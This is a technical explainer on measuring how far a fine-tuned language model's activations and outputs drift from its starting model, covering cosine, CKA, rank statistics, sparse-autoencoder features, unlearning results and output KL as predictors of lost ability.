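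For token-by-token comparisons, the developer has to store all of the starting model's activations, which take up about 63 megabytes per layer at 16 bits per value in Wang's setup. Statistics based on the mean and covariance need only about 8 megabytes per layer at 64 bits, regardless of the number of tokens. Wang ran the model in 16-bit precision but added up the covariance in 64-bit, which keeps rounding errors from building up over 31,000 tokens. To check the whole procedure, the developer can measure the starting model twice. Any drift between the two measurements is an error or numerical noise.

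### Comparing each token with itself

In the formulas below, xᵢ is the starting model's vector for token i at some layer, and yᵢ is the checkpoint's vector for the same token. There are N tokens, and each vector has d numbers. X and Y are the matrices whose rows are the xᵢ and yᵢ, respectively.

**Mean cosine** is the average over tokens of

cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) = xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖),

where ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the vector. It is 1 when every vector keeps its direction. **L2 drift** is the average of ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖, the distance each vector has moved, and dividing by ‖xᵢ‖ makes it relative to the vector's original length.

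Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and measured mean cosine every 400 training examples. On the three larger tasks, the mean cosine was still at least 0.96 at every measured layer after 2,000 examples. If a vector keeps its length, its relative L2 drift is √(2(1 − cos)), so even a cosine of 0.96 means that it has moved by 28% of its length. A cosine of 0.996, which Chopra reports for an early layer, means that it has moved by 9%.

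Cosine can also stay high because all the vectors share a large component that carries little information. If a token's vector changes from (100, 1, 0) to (100, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, it would be 0. Subtracting the starting model's average vector from both x and y removes much of this effect. Subtracting each model's own average would too, but it would also erase any shift common to all tokens.

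**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) compares the relations between tokens. Each model gives a table of dot products between every pair of tokens, and CKA scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a form that avoids building those tables:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the mean of each column of X and Y must be subtracted first. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained from different random starting points, where coordinate 7 of one network doesn't correspond to coordinate 7 of the other, so they chose a measure that stays the same when the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. A checkpoint inherits its coordinates from the starting model, so computing the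 cosine directly also makes sense. The directions with the largest variance dominate CKA, which causes some of the blind spots that the next section examines.

These three measures are paired, which means that they need the same tokens in the same order. (Output KL is paired too, but it compares predictions, not activations.)

### Comparing whole distributions

Other measures treat the activations as a cloud of points, without recording which point belongs to which token. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning swaps them. The cloud is unchanged, so every measure in this group shows no change, while mean cosine falls from 1 to 0. But these measures also work when the tokens don't match, for instance when each checkpoint writes its own answers.

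The **Fréchet distance** between Gaussian fits summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its square is

‖μ_Y − μ_X‖² + tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2(Σ_X^½ Σ_Y Σ_X^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far the centre has moved and the second how much the spread has changed. In one dimension the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean goes from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 2 to 3, the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Two clouds with the same mean and covariance have a distance of 0 even if their shapes differ in other ways.

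**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) can pick up those other differences. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how close two vectors are:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure closeness within each cloud, and the last measures closeness between them. With the plain dot product as the kernel, MMD is only the distance between the two means. A common alternative is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as close. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between points when they used this kernel for CKA. A monitor should take σ from the starting model and keep it fixed, because recomputing it at each checkpoint would hide part of the change. Comparing all pairs among 31,000 tokens takes almost a billion kernel evaluations per term, so a fixed random sample of a few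 thousand tokens is more practical.

### Counting directions

Each remaining statistic describes a single model, so the developer computes it for both the starting model and the checkpoint and takes the difference as the drift. Three of these statistics are computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, which give the variance along each of d perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues sum to the total variance, T.

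**Effective rank** is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = λᵢ/T is the share of the variance along direction i. It equals m when m directions share the variance equally.

**RankMe** is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the activation table divided by the sum of all singular values (plus a tiny constant for numerical stability). *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) computes it without centring. In a centred version, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so directions with little variance count for more than they do in effective rank. The names cause confusion because Garrido and colleagues took the formula from Roy and Vetterli (2007), who called it the effective rank.

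**k₉₅** is the smallest number of directions that together hold 95% of the variance.

The table shows how these three respond to small changes in an invented layer with four dimensions.

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Centred RankMe | k₉₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.18 | 2.23 | 1 |
| 97, 1, 1, 0 | 1.12 | 1.77 | 1 |
| 48.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 2.57 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their entropy is 0.168, and exp(0.168) = 1.18. RankMe uses the square roots, which are 9.85, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares are 0.767, 0.078, 0.078 and 0.078, so the entropy is 0.80 and exp(0.80) = 2.23.

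In the second row, one of the small directions has vanished. Effective rank falls by 5% and centred RankMe by 20%, while k₉₅ does not change. In the third row, only the dominant direction has changed, losing half its variance, but effective rank rises by 13% and k₉₅ doubles. Whether these increases matter depends on what the dominant direction represents, which in language models is often something of little interest.

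**Mean pairwise similarity** is the average cosine between the vectors of two different tokens in the same model:

s = (1 / N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The mean cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors, s, is high when the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Computing it doesn't require comparing each of the roughly 480 million pairs among 31,000 tokens. If each of the N vectors is scaled to length 1 and S is their sum, then s = (‖S‖² − N)/(N(N − 1)). Wang also notes that when all the vectors have the same length, s is 1 minus a multiple of their total variance. Tracking both therefore gives a monitor no more information than tracking one.

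Centring can noticeably change RankMe because language-model activations have a large average vector, which counts as a direction of its own if it isn't removed. In some runs of one of Wang's damaged conditions, centring reversed whether RankMe rose or fell. This matters when judging whether a falling rank means lost reasoning.

Garrido and colleagues validated RankMe on image models trained without labels. They advise using it only to compare runs of the same method, since other things besides rank affect performance. By the same reasoning, a lower RankMe after SFT than after RL fine-tuning wouldn't show which model is better.

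A useful statistic responds to changes that matter and is unaffected by those that don't. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts dozens of measures by the transformations that leave them unchanged. The table does the same for the statistics above. In the table, "rotate" means that all of the checkpoint's activations turn together relative to the starting model's.

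| Statistic | Needs matched tokens | Changes if all activations double | Changes if all activations rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | yes | no | yes |
| L2 drift | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | no | no |
| Fréchet distance | no | yes | yes |
| MMD (fixed σ) | no | yes | yes |
| RankMe, effective rank, k₉₅ | no | no | no |
| Mean pairwise similarity | no | no | no |

Doubling the activations does little harm in most current language models, because each block normalises its input. Rotating them is harmless only if the later layers have adjusted to the rotation, so a measure that ignores rotation could miss a harmful change.

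### The metric audit and massive activations

Wang computed the rank statistics on Qwen3-0.6B as released, so none of the differences below come from fine-tuning. Per-token normalisation divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives all token vectors the same length.

| Layer | Normalisation | Variance along the largest direction | Effective rank | RankMe | Centred RankMe |
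|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | none | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120.13 | 121.24 |
| 14 | per token | 5.8% | 308.96 | 718.24 | 782.25 |
| last | none | 13.4% | 192.90 | 770.63 | 822.50 |
| last | per token | 13.1% | 192.19 | 765.11 | 818.28 |

At layer 14, an undamaged model has an effective rank of 1.06 out of 1,024. The lowest possible value is 1, so no threshold on this statistic could detect a collapse. Normalising the vectors raises it to 308.96. RankMe is 120 without normalisation, so it has room to fall, but it also rises about sixfold with normalisation. Normalisation hardly changes the statistics at the last layer, because the model's own final normalisation has already made the vectors similar in length.

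A few enormous values cause this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. They found that in LLaMA2-7B at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a hidden state were massive, with the largest about 10,000 times the median. These values sit in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink near the end.

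Massive activations are essential to the model but carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced them with their averages over other texts, accuracy didn't change. So values that are effectively constant across texts can account for most of the variance at a layer with massive activations.

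*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves that a single very long vector is enough to produce this result. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. Without centring, the largest direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In a passage of 256 tokens where the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, this minimum is 10,000/10,255, or 97.5%. Wang's passages average about 121 tokens, and a similar calculation with centring suggests that first-token vectors about 155 times as long as the rest would be enough to produce the 99.5%.

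Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing one early component's contribution to the first token, which kept that token's vector from becoming massive. The entropy of the middle-layer activations then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. A very low rank in the middle of a model is therefore normal and is not evidence of damage.

Rank can still dip in the middle layers, though less sharply, when it is computed in other ways. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) computed rank both from token covariances and directly from hidden states for 19,880 prompt-model combinations. With both methods, rank was lowest at an intermediate layer more than 99.7% of the time, but its average rise after that minimum was 23 with one method and 53 with the other. Rank values from different procedures are therefore not comparable, even when the overall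 pattern is the same.

Normalising every token avoids having to find all the tokens with massive activations. Removing only the first token instead should work in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, but in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on commas and on words such as "and" and "of".

Without normalisation, massive activations can also create drift that has nothing to do with ability. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued a pretraining run from near the point where the activations were largest. With weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero at every update, the median activation shrank by 11% at a constant learning rate. Without weight decay, activations kept growing. L2 drift, Fréchet distance and MMD would all register both changes. The ratio of the largest value to the median can also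 mislead, because it rises when the largest value falls more slowly than the median. The effect is probably smaller in fine-tuning, which is usually much shorter than pretraining, and Wang avoided it by setting weight decay to zero.

Per-token normalisation discards the length of each vector. If lengths might matter, the developer can record their average as a separate statistic. Wang decided not to also give every coordinate the same variance, because differences in variance between coordinates are part of what a rank statistic measures.

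### Sparse-autoencoder features

All of these statistics describe the geometry of activations, but not what any direction means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network intended to help with this. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognisable, such as computer code or the wording of a refusal.

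Chopra used public SAEs that Google had trained on the starting model, Gemma 3 1B. The largest has 262,144 features for activation vectors of 1,152 numbers. The SAE computes a weight for each feature and sets weights below a learned threshold to zero. Chopra kept the SAE fixed, ran it on the activations from before and after fine-tuning, and took the mean cosine between the two sets of weights. The table compares this with the cosine of the raw activations at the end of training.

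| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | SAE, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical inference) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50 training examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509, not 0.557, for MultiNLI at layer 22.) Chopra concludes that the raw activations look stable even though what they represent changes substantially.

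Part of the gap may come from the threshold. Suppose two features have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning moves their weights from 1.05 and 0.95 to 0.95 and 1.05. The cosine between the two pairs is 0.995 before thresholding. Thresholding changes the pairs to (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), whose cosine is 0. A small movement near the threshold therefore looks like one concept replacing another. Adding random noise of the same size to the starting activations and measuring how far the SAE cosine falls would be a useful control, but Chopra doesn't report one. The paper also doesn't test whether the models with more SAE drift had lost any ability.

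SAEs can also suggest which features have changed. Chopra took the main directions of change between the two sets of activations, nudged the starting activations along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. An AI model then sorted the affected features by their published descriptions. At layer 22, 4 of the 10 features affected by MultiNLI training were related to code, although the training data contains none. That could be a sign of side effects, but the sample is small.

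A dictionary fitted to the starting model can also go out of date. Fine-tuning may create directions that the dictionary lacks or turn an existing one slightly away from its entry, and a feature can then seem to fade while the model still uses it. The usual check is the share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

unexplained variance = Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where ŷᵢ is the SAE's reconstruction of yᵢ and ȳ is the average vector.

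Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries degrade slowly by this measure. They trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions, which had gone through far more training than Chopra's models. Unexplained variance rose by only 7–8% in total, including the 5% from the change of text. They then looked at tokens whose raw activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two models, about 13–17% of all tokens depending on the layer. The base and chat models shared only 10–50% of their active features on these tokens, yet the SAE's mean squared error was only 0.3–0.7 times the mean squared distance between the two models' activations. These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

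A developer who uses SAE drift should record unexplained variance at every checkpoint, on the same probe text. If unexplained variance stays nearly flat, a fall in the SAE cosine reflects changes in feature activity, apart from the threshold effect. If it rises, the dictionary no longer describes the model well, and some of the measured drift is an artefact. Training a new SAE on the checkpoint would improve the fit, but its features would not match the old ones one to one, so the developer could not compare them directly with the starting model's.

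## Why activations and ability can change separately

The statistics in the last section measure how much a model's activations have changed, but the model's answers depend on how its later layers use those activations. If the later layers change to match, the model can still answer correctly after a large change in activations. Even a tiny change can make the answers wrong if it removes something the later layers need.

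### Two constructions

In a made-up example, a layer gives each token a vector of two numbers. The first is roughly +9.95 or −9.95, depending on the topic of the text. The second is +1 or −1, depending on whether a column of digits in an addition produces a carry. Both average zero, so their variances are 99 and 1, and they are uncorrelated.

One layer computes Wx from its input x, and the next layer multiplies the result by V. If we replace W with RW, where R rotates every vector by 90°, and V with VR⁻¹, the next layer still produces VR⁻¹RWx = VWx, so the model gives the same answers. But each of the first layer's output vectors moves by 141% of its length, and the mean cosine between the old and new vectors falls from 1 to 0. Linear CKA stays at 1 because rotation doesn't change the dot products between token vectors.

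If W changes to RW but V stays the same, this layer's activations are the same as in the harmless case. But the next layer gets the topic where it used to get the carry, so the model can no longer add correctly. No statistic computed from this layer alone can distinguish the working model from the broken one. Later layers would show the difference, so it is useful to measure several layers.

For the second construction, leave everything in place and set the carry to zero. Then

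CKA = 99² / (√(99² + 1²) × 99) = 99/√9802 ≈ 0.99995.

The model now adds 47 and 38 and gets 75. If it never carries, it gets about 5% of random five-digit additions right, because the digits in all five columns must sum to 9 or less, and each column has a 55% chance of that.

| Change to the layer | Distance each vector moves | Linear CKA | Can the model still carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90°, adjust the next layer | 141% of its length | 1 | yes |
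| Rotate by 90°, leave the next layer alone | 141% | 1 | no |
| Delete the carry | 10% | 0.99995 | no |
| Delete the topic | 99% | 0.01 | yes |

CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so the topic counts 9,801 times as much as the carry. L2 drift responds more strongly to the lost carry, but a 10% drift is unremarkable because ordinary fine-tuning moved the vectors at an early layer of Chopra's models by about 9%.

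An exact rotation is unlikely in practice. It leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not directly favor one, and many weight matrices in a real transformer would have to change together. Partial versions, in which one layer drifts and the following layers adapt, seem more plausible. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget chosen data, argues that CKA's insensitivity to rotation and scaling is an advantage because it keeps the score stable when training noise or a learning-rate schedule changes the size of the activations but not the relations between them.

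The lost carry is the more worrying case. Wang found that one direction at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B held 99.5% of the variance before normalisation. By the same calculation, deleting the other 1,023 directions would leave linear CKA above 0.9999.

### Deleting directions from BERT

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests similarity measures for this weakness on real activations. It evaluates each measure on sensitivity, meaning that the measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity, meaning that it ignores changes that don't.

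The study compared CKA with two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is how far apart two sets of activations remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. PWCCA finds directions that the two sets share and depends much less on how much variance each direction carries.

The specificity test used pairs of BERT models, an older kind of language model, that differed only in their random starting point. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. The random starting point therefore affected PWCCA distances more than the difference between an early layer and a late one did. CKA did better on this test and could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10.

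In the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components of the activations (perpendicular directions ranked by variance), starting with those of lowest variance. They trained a simple classifier to judge from the remaining activations whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two models with different random starting points. On the intact last layer, the classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

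| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

According to the paper's introduction, CKA failed to detect changes outside the top 10 components. The last layer has 768 components, so deleting 97% leaves about 23. The safest reading is probably "roughly the top ten or twenty".

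A fine-tuning monitor compares a checkpoint with the model it came from. These two should be much more similar than models trained from different random starts, so the developer can set a far lower threshold for drift. That helps only if healthy fine-tuning changes CKA less than the damage does. In the invented layer, losing the carry lowers CKA by 0.00005, and almost any real change to the topic direction would hide that drop.

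Ding and colleagues also tested whether models with more distant activations behaved more differently, using a rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement in order, 0 for none). The most relevant test used 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI, a test of logical inference, with different random seeds. They did about equally well on ordinary MultiNLI questions, but their accuracy on a set of harder questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Activation distances correlated with the differences in accuracy on the harder questions at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. The activations were recorded on ordinary MultiNLI text, so they carried some information about failures on a different set of questions. This is encouraging, but the distances were measured from the model that scored best on the harder questions, and a developer can't identify that model without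 testing on them.

With 100 smaller BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24 on questions about antonyms. On questions about numbers they were 0.03 to 0.12, and in most layers they weren't statistically distinguishable from zero. Correlations were also low for image models tested on corrupted pictures, averaging 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for. Monitoring a fine-tuning run involves only the variation from fine-tuning. Still, none of the measures was useful on the number questions, which are the closest of these tests to multi-step reasoning.

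A developer can avoid some of CKA's bias towards large directions by recording the change along each principal component separately. The measurements in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) would allow this, because the paper computes the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations once per layer and projects the activations of later versions of the model onto those same components. In the invented layer, recording each component separately would show a total loss along the carry and no change along the topic. But a real layer has hundreds or thousands of small components, and a developer can't tell from their variance which ones matter, so raising an alarm whenever any of them changed would produce many false alarms.

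### Changing CKA without changing the answers

CKA can also fall a long way while a network works as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the activation vectors move together and the rest stay put. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the old and new activations approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √P.

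Here ρ is the share of vectors in the smaller group, m is that group's original average after centring, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and P = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is another measure of how many directions carry the variance. The smaller group can be a single vector. In a probe set of 31,000 tokens with P = 100, moving one token's vector of average length far enough would lower CKA to about 10/31,000, or 0.0003, with every other vector unchanged.

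Their experiments used image classifiers. They took one network's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved the activations for one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one picture also lowered CKA drastically, although they had to move very far.

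They then retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores while keeping its original outputs. CKA scores are often shown in a grid that compares every layer of a network with every other. They could make all the layers look alike or as different as possible, and accuracy only fell from 85.9% to 85.5% or 85.4%. They also made the grid show pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, at about the same accuracy.

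Nobody fine-tunes a language model to manipulate its CKA scores. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never meet the problematic changes, and that caution matters most when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, whereas the developer of a fine-tuned model knows the procedure. But massive activations are natural outliers, so a few vectors can dominate a language model's CKA without deliberate manipulation. Per-token normalisation limits this by capping how far any vector can move.

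Later work has not settled on a better measure. A 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues found little research on how similarity in activations relates to similarity in behaviour, and no measure that did best in every test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with model stitching, which joins the front of one network to the back of another and tests how well the combination works. It reports that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and that, in one variant of the comparison, CKA could differ significantly from the similarity found by stitching. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and checking what each is sensitive to. That is sensible for a monitor too, but agreement between measures is weak reassurance if they all give most weight to the same large directions.

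### Did the changed features mean lost ability?

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could include a separate feature for the carry. In Chopra's fine-tuned models, feature similarity fell much further than raw cosine similarity (to 0.557 against 0.960 at layer 22 on MultiNLI), but that drop alone doesn't show whether the change affected the models' abilities.

Chopra didn't measure accuracy on any task before or after training, so nobody knows whether the change in activations reflects lost ability. There are some reasons to doubt that it does. Each model's activations were measured on 100 held-out examples of the task it was learning (13 for tool calling), so some of the change was presumably the new skill itself. Much of the change also came early. The first 400 of 2,000 training examples account for 59% of the total fall in feature cosine at layer 22 on MultiNLI and 71% on GSM8K. The tool-calling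 model had seen only 50 examples when its feature cosine at that layer reached 0.873. It would be surprising if 50 examples at a modest learning rate had destroyed much ability, though this is a guess without an accuracy test.

The shape of the change supports the same conclusion, at least in the early layer. At layer 7, one direction accounts for 79% of the variance in the change on MultiNLI and 68% on GSM8K. At layer 22, the figures are 33% and 17%. A change along one main direction could reflect something as simple as a new format, but the more scattered change at layer 22 is harder to explain that way.

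The feature cosine has the same weakness as the raw cosine. If the invented layer has one feature for the topic, with a weight of 9.95, and one for the carry, with a weight of 1, deleting the carry feature leaves a cosine of 0.995, the same as without the SAE. To benefit from the SAE, the developer has to watch features individually and know which ones the reasoning depends on. Developers could test feature similarity directly by measuring it alongside reasoning scores in the same runs, using reasoning text as the probe set, and checking whether runs with more feature change lost more ability than others with the same raw cosine.

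### When activations distinguish what tests can't

The best evidence that activations can reveal lost ability comes from machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget, retrained them briefly, and checked what came back to find out whether the forgotten material was gone or only suppressed.

Their main summary statistic, the mean PCA distance, measures how far the average activation at each layer has moved along the two largest principal components of the original model's activations. These distances are then averaged over layers.

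The table shows results for Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, after 100 rounds of training that raised its loss on scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model scored 39.6% on GSM8K. The distances are averages over four random seeds.

| Learning rate | GSM8K after unlearning | GSM8K after relearning | Mean PCA distance before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.3% | 39.9% | 9.6 |
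| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 39.9% | 11.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 133 |

A capability test doesn't distinguish the last two rows. Neither does held-out loss, which had become infinite in all three rows, even on text the model was supposed to retain. The PCA distance differs by a factor of more than ten, even before any relearning. The relearning data was the same abstracts and code, so the model recovered its grade-school mathematics without training on any, which makes it likely that the ability had survived the unlearning.

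Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the weights changed. A small change near the output can ruin the probabilities without changing what the earlier layers compute, and a little retraining can repair the damage. When many layers change a lot, each layer receives distorted input and distorts it further.

A similar pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B after six rounds of unlearning on competition mathematics. GSM8K accuracy fell from 80% to 0% at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. After relearning, it was 83% in one case and 1% in the other. The relearning data was mathematics this time, so practice may have contributed to the recovery. CKA fell almost to zero in the last layers at high learning rates.

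These results are limited evidence that measuring activations would help monitor fine-tuning. In the table, the learning rate alone separates the recoverable runs from the unrecoverable one, and the developer already knows the learning rate. Xu and colleagues also ran four other unlearning methods on Yi-6B at the same learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Methods with larger PCA distances before relearning recovered less accuracy on the forgotten data. The distances were 25, 32, 40 and 46, and accuracy recovered to 61%, 52%, 46% and 41%. But accuracy before relearning was 7.9%, 4.8%, 2.3% and 1.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked the methods in the same order.

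Similar distances can go with very different amounts of recovery in different models. A distance of 32 went with full recovery in Yi-6B, while a distance of 34 went with almost none in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When two runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct used different unlearning methods, the one with the larger distance recovered more. It recovered to 77% accuracy at a distance of 2.6, while the other recovered to 44% at a distance of 1.3. Xu and colleagues say that precise thresholds are hard to define because they depend on the method and the task.

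Whether a loss of ability seems irreversible also depends on how the model is retrained. The Yi-6B model at a distance of 32 had zero accuracy on the data it was meant to forget. Retraining on a tenth of that data raised accuracy to 67%. The same amount of unrelated text had no effect, but ten times as much raised accuracy to 66%. Prompts and worked examples left it at or below 0.03%.

It seems reasonably safe to treat very large movement along a model's main directions as a possible sign of serious damage. A score of 0% alone can't distinguish such damage from suppression. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes a model this drastically. The PCA distance also compares only average positions, so it would stay at zero if the invented layer lost its carry, which averages zero both before and after the deletion.

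### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more basic obstacle, which a better statistic wouldn't remove, is that accuracy depends on which answers are correct. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions. Its accuracy is 100% if "yes" is always correct, but 50% if half of the correct answers are "no". The questions, the activations and the model's confidence are identical in both cases, so no calculation using only these can give the right accuracy in both.

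*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves that identifying a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. If someone could compute every predictor's accuracy without labels, they could pick the most accurate one. Any method that works must therefore rest on assumptions, stated or not, about how the new data differs from the old.

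Average Thresholded Confidence estimates a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from its confidence. It uses labelled data to choose a confidence threshold. If a model is right on 62% of the labelled examples, the threshold is set so that 62% of them exceed it. If only 44% of new, unlabelled examples exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 44%. In tests on image collections and other datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence keeps roughly the same relation to being right. A fine-tuned model that has become more confident without becoming more accurate would break that assumption.

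Garg and colleagues consider a fixed model and changing data, whereas a drift monitor has fixed probe text and a changing model. The developer may even know the correct answers to the probe problems, but a drift statistic doesn't use them. It has to get from "the activations moved this much" to "the model solves fewer problems", and it needs assumptions for that:

- Damage changes the activations at the measured layers. This fails if the damage is in the output embeddings, so output KL is a useful companion measure.
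- The statistic gives enough weight to the directions that reasoning uses. The developer can test this by deleting groups of directions from the starting model, letting it solve problems in that state, and comparing the fall in its score with the change in the statistic.
- The probe text calls on the ability in question. A set of ordinary prose contains very few carries.
- Harmless learning moves the statistic less than damage does. Checking this takes runs that a reasoning test has judged undamaged, preferably with different data and learning rates.
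- The relation between drift and ability is the same in the new run as in the runs used to learn it.

Garg and colleagues' result bears most directly on the last assumption. The developer can't confirm that assumption from the new run's activations, so they have to give the new model some reasoning problems and mark its answers.

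## How well drift from the starting model predicts forgetting

Several research groups have fine-tuned many copies of a model in different ways, measured how far each copy moved from the starting model, and checked whether the copies that moved furthest also forgot the most. The best-supported predictor is output KL, one of the simpler measures that an activation monitor has to improve on.

### Forward and reverse output KL

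KL can run in either direction. If the starting model gives the next token y the probability π₀(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it π(y), then, summing over all possible tokens,

forward KL = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

reverse KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Suppose there are only two tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows what happens as fine-tuning raises the probability of one of them.

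| Fine-tuned probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

In the third row, forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61. It keeps growing as the fine-tuned model's probability for the second token falls toward zero, because the starting model produced that token half the time. Reverse KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, because the fine-tuned model hardly ever produces that token. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to the loss of output the starting model used to produce, while reverse KL is more sensitive to new output it would rarely have produced.

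Some papers average KL over tokens and others add it up over a whole answer. An average of 0.02 per token comes to 10 over a 500-token answer, so values from different papers are often not comparable.

### KL and activation change in a small network

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting after both SFT and RL. Because RL on language models takes a lot of computation, they did most of the search on a three-layer network that classifies images. They pretrained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The digit task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture. Each picture of a digit therefore has five correct labels, so two networks can both score perfectly while giving quite different answers.

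They fine-tuned the network with two versions of RL and three versions of SFT, using 15 learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.001. With the checkpoints saved during training, this gave about 500 points per method. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to all the points and computed R², the share of variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
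| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| L2 activation change | 0.55 |
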